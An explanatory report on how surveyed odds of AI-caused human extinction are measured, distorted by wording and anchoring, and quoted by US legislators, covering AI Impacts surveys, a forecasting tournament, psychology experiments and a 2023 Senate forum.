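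The answers also break a rule of probability. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet it got the higher median in both years. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that the gap might be due to chance or to the tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Chance is less convincing now that the same gap has appeared in a much larger sample.

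The "extremely bad" outcome in the five-outcome question would seem to include extinction and much else, but the mean probability respondents gave it in 2023 was well below the means for the direct questions. Perhaps dividing 100 percent among good and bad futures made respondents give the good ones more weight.

A speaker can also choose between the median and the mean. Grey and Segerie cite the survey as showing a mean extinction risk of 14.4 percent within 100 years. The mean is correct, but the question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. A few very high answers can produce this gap. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 56 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 14.4 percent. The median is closer to what a typical researcher thinks, because the mean depends more on how high the most worried researchers' answers are.

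Press reports mixed up the questions. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described a 5 percent chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity, but the median answer to the question about control was 10 percent. The 5 percent figure came from a different question. The article also presented the median respondent's estimate as the view of researchers as a group.

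Wording had an even larger effect on predictions about timing. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events seem nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap, though the questions also differed in other ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, rightly uses this gap as a warning about framing. But it describes the 2047 event as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the survey's.

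### The people who didn't answer

The 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15 percent of those contacted took part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate concern in the field. Among respondents, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as everyone else to take part, their true share would be about 23 percent.

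Several researchers raised this and related objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the perspective of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people would be more likely to respond. Others pointed to the group's funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI.

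Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 or the equivalent, which gave people with no interest in extinction a reason to take part. Of those who started, 95 percent finished, so the dropout problem of 2022 was largely resolved. She also argues that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders.

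Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of superhuman machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. This is good evidence against the claim that activists produced the median, but the share at 10 percent or more could still be too high if worried people were overrepresented. The published paper doesn't establish how much respondents who had thought more about the subject differ from the rest. In one appendix table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about it gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10 percent. Another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5 percent, and the two figures can't both be correct for the same group.

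Mitchell's guess about junior researchers was partly right. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But their lower response rate made little difference to the result, since 59 percent of respondents with that many citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

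Dietterich's complaint is harder to answer with data, because it concerns how respondents reached their numbers rather than who took part. He doubts that people filling in a survey are doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Grace largely accepts this and says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. She also concedes that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead, since some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments.

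### Other surveys of experts

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in 2024. Its FAQ, published around October 2025, when the 2023 survey appeared in a journal, still described the 2024 results as coming soon. By then the 2023 figures were two years old, and AI had advanced a great deal.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2025. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest researchers are not concerned about an existential threat. This need not contradict the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts criticises what appears to be the same survey for its response rate of 4 percent and for excluding about a fifth of completed responses. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but the lower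 response rate does leave more room for bias.

Surveys of other groups have produced very different numbers. In a 2019 survey that AI Impacts didn't run, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2 percent to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36 percent of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The attendees were leaders and thinkers in the movement to reduce such risks, and many of them presumably chose that work because they thought the danger was high.

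### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament aimed to get better estimates by having people with different kinds of expertise argue and try to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range predictions, and experts on existential risks. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast alone at first, then in teams.

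The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI by 2100, so unlike the AI Impacts questions it had a fixed date and didn't include disempowerment. Grace and colleagues list the medians:

| Group | Median chance of AI extinction by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
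| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how far each median might have moved with a different sample of similar people, not how uncertain the risk itself is. The AI experts' median is about eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the experts' interval is wide enough that the two intervals overlap slightly.

The AI experts' median estimate also depended on the time horizon, at 0.02 percent by 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050. A legislator who heard "3 percent" and took it to mean the next few years would overstate the experts' 2030 estimate more than a hundredfold.

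The superforecasters earned their track record on questions that resolved within a few years, and no one has a track record of forecasting extinction. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Those most worried about AI also made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, so their views are hard to test soon. Months of discussion did little to bring the two sides together, so the disagreement probably isn't just due to one side never having heard the other's arguments.

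### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The tournament's organisers also surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100. When the organisers then gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to about 1 in 15 million.

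The second answer, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times smaller than the first, 5 percent. Grace and colleagues report a similar gap, of nearly six orders of magnitude, in the public's estimates of existential risk from AI. No survey of AI researchers has shown an effect close to this size.

The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the organisers added examples and changed the answer format at the same time. The examples may have reminded people how small a probability can be, or pulled their answers towards the numbers shown, an effect psychologists have studied in the laboratory. The "1 in X" format may also have made tiny probabilities easier to express, since people asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed two more groups: one that saw the examples and answered in percentages, and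 one that answered in odds without examples.

The experiment also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as an asteroid, at about 1 in 23,000. The public's figure of 1 in 15 million was supposed to cover natural causes, nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, yet it is about 650 times lower. It seems more likely that most of these people had no settled estimate and produced a number to suit the question.

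It is an open question whether AI researchers would respond the same way. AI Impacts doubts that their 5 percent stands for a tiny probability. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would probably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny probability. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that has found the effect. These arguments are reasonable, but asking researchers the "1 in X" question would be a better test, and it would be easy to do in the next wave of the survey.

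### An evening at Harvard

People's answers to a survey question can change within an hour, even when the wording stays the same. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

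Their question copied the AI Impacts wording on extinction or disempowerment, but added the condition that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the median rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent taking the midpoint of each range.

Much of that jump comes from the ranges. When the middle person in a group moves from one range to the next, the reported median jumps by 20 points, even if most people have barely changed their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

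Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten people are too few to show that experts respond differently.

The bigger limitation is that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Its median was 50 percent before Soares spoke, ten times the 2023 median for AI researchers on the question the poll copied, though the added condition and the two-year gap may explain part of the difference. About 180 people came, so the matched results leave out half the audience. Some of the people included may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer after the talk, even though the poll was anonymous. Without a comparison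 group that answered twice and heard no talk, it's impossible to say how much of the change came from the arguments.

A legislator should therefore be wary of a poll taken at a briefing or a campaign event. It can show that a presentation was persuasive, but an equally good speaker on the other side might have lowered the same audience's estimates of the risk.

### What a legislator can take from one percentage

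A survey percentage is good evidence about opinion. The AI Impacts surveys are enough to refute a witness who tells a committee that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction. Most respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level outcome under all four wordings, and the median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the issue. These results are a sound reason to hold a hearing or fund a proper risk analysis.

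A survey percentage is much weaker evidence about the risk itself than about what AI researchers believe. The researchers know how the systems work, but they have no special skill in forecasting, and skilled forecasters gave a far lower probability of extinction by 2100 than AI experts did. That gap matters most to a committee that uses the number in a calculation, because switching from one group's figure to the other's would change the result by a factor of eight. Like a single p(doom), a survey percentage is also of little help in choosing a policy.

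A legislator could accurately cite the 2023 survey by saying that about 2,700 AI researchers were asked to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and that 38 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. This is longer than "half of AI researchers", but it includes what the researchers were asked.

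## How a number heard first changes later estimates

A senator who has just heard a famous scientist put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent may give a higher estimate than one who has just heard 2 percent. Psychologists call this effect of an earlier number on a later estimate "anchoring". It is among the most reliable effects in psychology, but most studies have used numbers that carry little or no information and quantities that matter much less than human survival. It's less clear how strong the effect would be at a Senate hearing, or how much of a senator's response to the scientist's number would be a mistake.

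### The wheel of fortune

The best-known experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel land on 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it land on 65.

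The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect as the difference between the two groups' answers divided by the difference between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers ended up as far apart as the anchors. Since a wheel has nothing to do with the United Nations, the index should have been 0.

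Figures from psychology studies can also change when later papers repeat them. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lower median as 15 percent instead of 25. With that value the index would be 30/55, or 0.55, making the effect appear one and a half times as large.

Paying people for accurate answers didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can supply their own anchors. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

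### Why an earlier number has this effect

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon. If so, people with less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 people, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, and found no such effect of time. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring itself disappeared. They recommend discarding the current version of the model, although they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea.

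Newer evidence also supports adjustment. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes an experiment on 1,968 people that varied many features of the anchoring task at once. People anchored more when they had to keep something else in mind, as expected if adjusting takes effort. The results also fitted a "noise" account, in which people with only a vague sense of a quantity are easier to sway.

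A second explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether the African share could be 65 percent thinks of facts that fit a high share, such as the size of the continent, and those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) describe the classic evidence in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* The number in the question changed people's estimates of the Brandenburg Gate's height when researchers asked whether the gate was higher or lower than 150 metres (or 25), but not when they asked whether it was wider or narrower, presumably because facts about width are little help in judging height. But Röseler and colleagues cite failed attempts to replicate a key result of the theory, and the metastudy's results fit adjustment better.

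In the third explanation, the anchor changes people's sense of the scale without changing their beliefs. Someone who has just been thinking about 1 percent may feel that 10 percent is a lot, and so would choose a lower number to express the same degree of worry. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, reports that supporters of this theory have run many experiments in which anchors changed people's answers without seeming to change their beliefs. Bystranowski and colleagues judge that the evidence favours neither this theory nor selective recall, and that each may explain some cases.

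Finally, people may take the number as a hint. On this view, described in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024), people with little information reasonably assume that the experimenter mentioned the number for a reason. This explanation is less plausible when people can see that the number came from spinning a wheel.

These explanations have different consequences for policy. If the anchor changed only how senators use the percentage scale, one who says 15 percent instead of 5 is no more worried than before and may not act any differently. If the anchor made the senator recall reasons selectively, the senator would have a one-sided set of reasons as well as a higher number. A senator who took the figure as a hint treated it as evidence about the risk, whether or not it was good evidence.

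### The average effect, and what weakens it

Schley and Weingarten combined this research in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*. They collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one, and found an average effect of 0.825, measured by Hedges' g.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much answers vary within a group. It includes a slight correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means about 80 percent of people who saw the high anchor gave a higher answer than the average person who saw the low one. With no anchoring, it would be 50 percent. If senators' estimates of some risk had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of average size would put the two groups' averages about 8 points apart.

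The average effect remained large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But about 94 percent of the variation among the results came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular situation. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something. They found a moderate effect, smaller than Schley and Weingarten's average and weaker than the early experiments had suggested.

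Schley and Weingarten found that the first number had a weaker effect, or none, when it was random, when it measured something different from what people were estimating, and when people just happened to see it nearby. Effects were also smaller in studies that rewarded accuracy or tried to correct the bias, and they varied with whether people could tell from the number if the answer was higher or lower.

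The studies compared here differed in many other ways, so the comparisons can't establish what caused the different results. The metastudy is better evidence because it assigned such features to people at random. It confirmed that corrective measures and less informative anchors reduce the effect, and that more extreme anchors increase it. However, rewards and information about direction made little or no difference.

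### How closely a hearing resembles the laboratory

A senator who hears "a 20 percent chance that AI destroys humanity" is in some ways easy to anchor. The figure is for the same risk the senator might later estimate. It comes from an expert rather than the random spin of a wheel, and it is far above what most people would say unprompted if they had been thinking in fractions of a percent. Nobody knows the true value, and in the metastudy, people who felt they knew less about a subject anchored more.

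In most laboratory studies, the researcher first asks people to compare the anchor with the quantity they will estimate. Witnesses at hearings seldom ask for such a comparison, but this difference may not matter much. In the legal studies that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, people who only saw a number in the case materials also shifted their judgments toward it, and asking for a comparison didn't reliably strengthen the effect.

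However, the number has to mean something. In five small experiments, Onuki and colleagues had Japanese adults estimate the average weight of Czechs. Seeing only "150" or "25" beforehand had no reliable effect, and neither did seeing only the phrase "a very heavy person" or "a very light person". They found anchoring only in the last experiment, which combined the number with the phrase. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* similarly rejects the claim that unrelated numbers in the background influence people's estimates. The number of a committee room is therefore unlikely to affect a senator's estimate of risk, but a percentage attached to the word "extinction" has both the number and the meaning that Onuki's participants needed.

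A bigger difference is the time between hearing a number and acting on it. In the metastudy, a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little effect, but a page break lasts seconds. A senator may hear a figure in March and vote in September, after hearing dozens of others. Senators also rarely have to give a probability. They vote, sign letters and decide what to fund, so an effect on numerical estimates matters only if it changes those decisions.

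The experiment closest in subject to extinction odds concerned nuclear war. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous surveyed more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987 about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He first asked some of them whether it was greater or less than 1 percent, and others whether it was greater or less than 90 percent (99 in one version). A third group got no number. Those who started from 1 percent gave lower estimates than the third group, and those who started from 90 or 99 percent gave higher ones. How familiar people were with nuclear issues, and how worried they were, made no apparent difference.

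This is good evidence that people anchor even when estimating the risk of a catastrophe they have thought about and care about. Still, the numbers came from a questionnaire, and 1 and 90 percent are much further apart than the odds a senator is likely to hear from two witnesses.

Plous also warns that critics can influence people's estimates by mentioning a number, even to argue against it. In 1986 a newspaper columnist opposed missile defence by writing that even a system that stopped 99 percent of Soviet weapons might not be good enough, which gave readers the idea of a system that was 99 percent effective. Plous didn't test the column's effect, but Jensen Huang's complaints about Hinton's 10 percent could work the same way, because they introduce the number to people who had never heard it and Huang hasn't offered a different one.

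### Judges, estate agents and doctors

Judges often have to choose a number, and researchers have studied anchoring in judges more than in most other public officials. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal maximum. A plaintiff's mention of an award on a "court TV show" also influenced them. They gave shorter sentences when they answered in months instead of years. Similarly, members of the public gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction when they answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

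Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 legal experiments with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The effect (measured in Cohen's d, which is nearly identical to g) was 0.58 when the comparison group saw no anchor, and 0.91 when researchers compared high and low anchors. Correcting for publication bias reduced these to 0.40 and 0.62, still enough to change a sentence or an award. Professionals anchored slightly less than lay people, but the difference could be due to chance. Relevant numbers didn't have a clearly larger effect than irrelevant ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people were only responding to useful information. In one series of experiments, participants moved their sentences towards a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random.

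Some of the jury studies in their review fit the idea that anchors change the scale. When a plaintiff demanded more money, jurors awarded more, but they didn't think the plaintiff had suffered more.

A number seen beforehand can sway experts in other jobs too. Plous recounts a study in which estate agents toured a house in Tucson that a professional had appraised at $135,000. They all got the same ten-page packet, except for the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 appraised the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. Only about one agent in ten named the asking price among their top three considerations. An official may therefore sincerely deny that a famous person's odds influenced their own estimate.

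The most reassuring evidence comes from medicine. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, sent family doctors in Iowa the case of a woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung. They asked some doctors whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1 percent, and others whether it was more or less than 90 percent. The 191 doctors who replied gave average estimates of 23 percent after the low anchor and 53 percent after the high one, but the two groups didn't differ in what they chose to do next, from waiting to testing to treatment. In another experiment, HIV-positive patients estimated the chance that a partner had caught the virus when a condom broke at 43 percent after a low anchor and 64 percent after a high one, but the groups didn't differ in the care they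 recommended.

Doctors who gave higher estimates did choose more aggressive treatment on the whole, so they weren't ignoring their estimates. The anchor may have changed the number they gave without changing how worried they were. Another possible explanation is that a test is the sensible next step at either 23 or 53 percent, and for 112 of the doctors a test was the most aggressive step they chose. Brewer and colleagues also scored treatment on a scale with only three levels, which could miss small changes.

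Together, the medical and legal studies suggest that anchoring matters most when the decision is itself a number. A judge has to express a view of the case in months or dollars, and a legislator has to choose an amount when setting a fine or a research budget. Choosing whether to license AI developers or leave them alone is more like a doctor's decision to order a test, because neither decision is a number.

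Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to keep funding a failing project because of money already spent, to prefer the status quo and to change their minds about a risk when it was described differently. The study also examined how they valued the future, but it did not report on anchoring. Politicians with these biases are probably prone to anchoring too, but this is a guess.

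### A true figure can distort other estimates

Even a correct number can anchor estimates of something else. *Anchoring Effects in the Elicitation of Multidimensional Beliefs* (Lergetporer, Rittmannsberger and colleagues, 2025) used a 2017 survey in which 3,942 people in Germany estimated public spending in five areas. Some first saw the true figure for one area, either 27 billion euros for defence, 95 billion for education or 227 billion for social security. A control group saw no figure and guessed, for example, 25 billion for education and 55 billion for social security.

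People who saw the education or social security figure raised their estimates for the other areas. Those who saw the defence figure, which was lower than the control group's guess of about 40 billion, lowered their estimates for everything except culture. This was partly sensible, because one true figure gives an idea of how large government budgets are, and seeing one did lead to fewer wild guesses. But people who saw either of the two larger figures also raised their estimates for areas where spending was small, and their total error was larger than the control group's.

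People's ranking of the five areas hardly changed, but their views on what the government should spend changed somewhat. If risk estimates behave the same way, a legislator who hears 20 percent for AI might also give higher odds for an engineered pandemic but still rank the two dangers in the same order. Anchoring would then be less of a problem for a committee that uses the estimates only to rank dangers than for one that multiplies them by expected losses.

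### Attempts to reduce the effect

The simplest remedies for anchoring have mostly failed. Brewer and colleagues describe earlier researchers who offered $50 for the most accurate answer, warned people about anchoring and even told them which way the number would bias them, but none of this worked. In their own study, they told some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them with questions, but those doctors anchored just as much as the others. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter, also concludes that people who deliberately resist an anchor usually still move towards it.

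Corrective measures must work to a degree, since both Schley and Weingarten and the metastudy found smaller effects after them. Plous recommends thinking of an equally extreme number in the opposite direction. An official who has heard 20 percent, for example, could ask what the world would look like if the chance were one in a million. The legal experiments give this mixed support. In studies whose comparison group saw no anchor, the effect was smaller when a second, opposing number was present (0.40, against 0.63 without it). Studies that compared high and low anchors did not show this difference, and few studies tested a second number.

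A government can't easily solve the problem by picking advisers who resist anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, by Röseler, Weber and colleagues, found from more than 50,000 estimates that existing tests can't reliably measure how susceptible an individual is.

Asking for more than one number is a more promising approach. Holm and colleagues had 732 people estimate hotel prices in Rome after a question that mentioned either $134 or $546. Some gave a single average price, and others showed how they thought prices were distributed, from cheap rooms to expensive ones. The gap between the $134 and $546 groups was 2.4 times as large among people who gave a single number as among those who gave a distribution.

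Both the low and the high anchor also made people's distributions narrower than those of a control group that saw no anchor, an effect that would not have shown up if people had given only a single number. Someone who hears a casual risk figure might likewise become too sure of the range of possibilities, as well as estimate the risk too high or too low.

An official can't copy the hotel-price method exactly, because it relies on prices varying from room to room and human extinction either happens or doesn't. The nearest equivalent would be to divide 100 percent among several levels of harm, as AI Impacts had its respondents do, or among several periods in which a catastrophe might happen. It is an open question whether this would reduce anchoring on AI odds as much as the original method did for hotel prices.

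### Anchoring or reasonable learning

A senator who raises an estimate after hearing from Hinton may simply be learning from someone who knows more about AI. Suppose the senator starts at 1 percent, hears 20 percent, and decides to give the speaker's view a weight of 30 percent and the earlier view a weight of 70 percent. A simple average gives:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%

The senator could instead average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For 1 percent they are ln(1/99), or −4.60, and for 20 percent they are ln(20/80), or −1.39. The weighted average is:

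0.7 × (−4.60) + 0.3 × (−1.39) = −3.63

Converted back, this is odds of about 0.026 to 1, or a probability of about 2.6 percent.

The same trust in the same speaker therefore gives either 6.7 or 2.6 percent, depending on the method. Simple averaging suits a senator who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the speaker's figure is right and would otherwise stay at 1 percent. Averaging log-odds keeps the result closer to a small starting estimate because it compares probabilities by ratio, so a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts as a big step. Under Bayes' rule, a senator who uses simple averaging acts as if the warning were about seven times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. For a senator who averages log-odds, the factor is about 2.6. Both could be reasonable, so it is hard to tell from the final number alone whether either senator is biased.

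The anchoring index has the same limitation. If everyone takes a simple average and gives the anchor a weight of 0.3, the index comes out at exactly 0.3, whatever their reason for doing so. The experiments show how little the index depends on whether the number deserved attention:

| What people estimated | Low and high anchor | Answers after each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| African share of UN members | 10% and 65%, from a wheel | 25% and 45% | 0.36 |
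| Chance of a lung clot (doctors) | 1% and 90%, in a question | 23% and 53% | 0.34 |
| Chance of HIV infection (patients) | 1% and 90%, in a question | 43% and 64% | 0.24 |
| Value of a house (estate agents) | $119,900 and $149,900, as asking price | $114,204 and $128,754 | 0.49 |

The answers are medians for the wheel and averages for the others. An asking price is some guide to a house's value, so the estate agents' index can reasonably be above 0. For the wheel, an index above 0 reflects an error, yet the two indexes aren't far apart.

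An experimenter would have to vary both the size of the number and its source to tell bias from trust. Some participants would hear 2 percent and others 20 percent. Within each group, some would learn that a computer had picked the number at random and others that it came from a named scientist. A third group would hear no number. Among people who knew the number was random, any gap between the estimates of those who heard 2 percent and those who heard 20 percent would be bias. If the gap was larger among people who heard the number from the scientist, the increase would be the effect of trust.

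That trust could be excessive. To check, the experimenter could add questions with known answers, show participants the adviser's past accuracy, and calculate how much weight the advice deserved. Participants should also answer again some weeks later. They should choose a policy as well as a percentage, because the doctors changed their estimates without changing their choices.

None of the experiments above randomly assigned policymakers to see a technology leader's estimate of AI risk and then measured their own estimates. The Harvard poll is closer in subject, but it was not a randomised experiment on policymakers. A researcher could run one with real quotations by showing legislative staff either Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" or his "more than 50 percent", chosen at random, and comparing the estimates they then give.

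## How extinction odds are used in legislatures

Extinction odds can reach a legislature when a member asks an expert for them or quotes them in a speech, when a witness includes them in testimony, or when a sponsor writes them into a bill. Most of these have happened in the US Congress. Members have quoted odds and argued from them, and in September 2026 dozens responded to a warning from inside Anthropic that came with a number. But their bills would regulate AI by its abilities, computing power or electricity use, and no known provision in them depends on how likely extinction is.

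### Schumer asks for everyone's p(doom)

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a forum on the long-term risks of AI by asking all the participants for their p(doom). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* relied on people in the room, one of whom called it "kind of surreal" and said that people gave answers that varied widely or declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but wouldn't give his own number.

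The guest list made a wide spread of estimates likely. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists fifteen participants besides Schumer. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, senior people from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how advanced AI could go wrong. But Schumer had also invited a venture capitalist, the chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics and an assistant professor of data science. Some of them had probably never tried to estimate p(doom) and had no particular reason to.

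According to Axios, the question was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, being "disastrous for humanity". The report mentions no time span or condition, so one guest may have answered for the next decade and another for all time. If guests answered aloud in turn, later speakers could also have shifted their numbers towards the first. Schumer's staff could have avoided both problems by sending out a precisely worded question beforehand, as Larry Brilliant did for his 2005 meeting on avian flu. Fifteen written answers to the same question would have been a small survey of opinion, but the forum produced no figure that anyone could quote.

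Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected. That is a sensible thing to learn from experts, but he could have learned it without asking for percentages.

The official record doesn't show that Schumer asked the p(doom) question, and the prepared text of *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023) doesn't contain it. In that text, he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms", said the goal was not to cause panic, and asked guests to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

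Hodan Omaar is an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) complained that phrases such as "God-like AI" convey a narrative more than facts. Schumer's own opening statement mentioned a "digital god". Omaar urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims" and compared fears about AI to earlier worries that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

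Her statement contains no odds, and her objection applies only partly to p(doom). A percentage is less emotive than talk of a god, and it at least commits the speaker to a position others can dispute. The collider comparison is also limited, because one false alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false, and Omaar herself wrote that policymakers shouldn't ignore the risks. Because policymakers can't know which experts are right, she proposed an institute to develop tests for artificial general intelligence and plan a response in case someone builds it.

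Little followed from the forum, at least at first. Senator Mike Rounds, one of its organisers, said the group was considering "five or six" bills but wouldn't name any. After an afternoon session on national security, Schumer reported agreement that the country should invest more in AI for defence. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told Axios that defence AI should get 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. A budget committee could use that figure directly, whatever its merits, unlike the answers given that morning.

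### Hearings where witnesses gave no odds

Witnesses at two well-known hearings were more reticent about extinction odds than podcast guests. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, whose chairman, Richard Blumenthal, raised human extinction in his opening remarks. The discussion repeatedly returned to runaway AI, but none of the three gave a probability of extinction.

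Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. He told the senators there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would fill the gaps in knowledge that keep most people from making them. Less than three months later he told a podcast host that he had often put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. He may have thought such a guess was fine for a podcast but not for testimony, or he may have wanted senators to deal with the nearer danger first.

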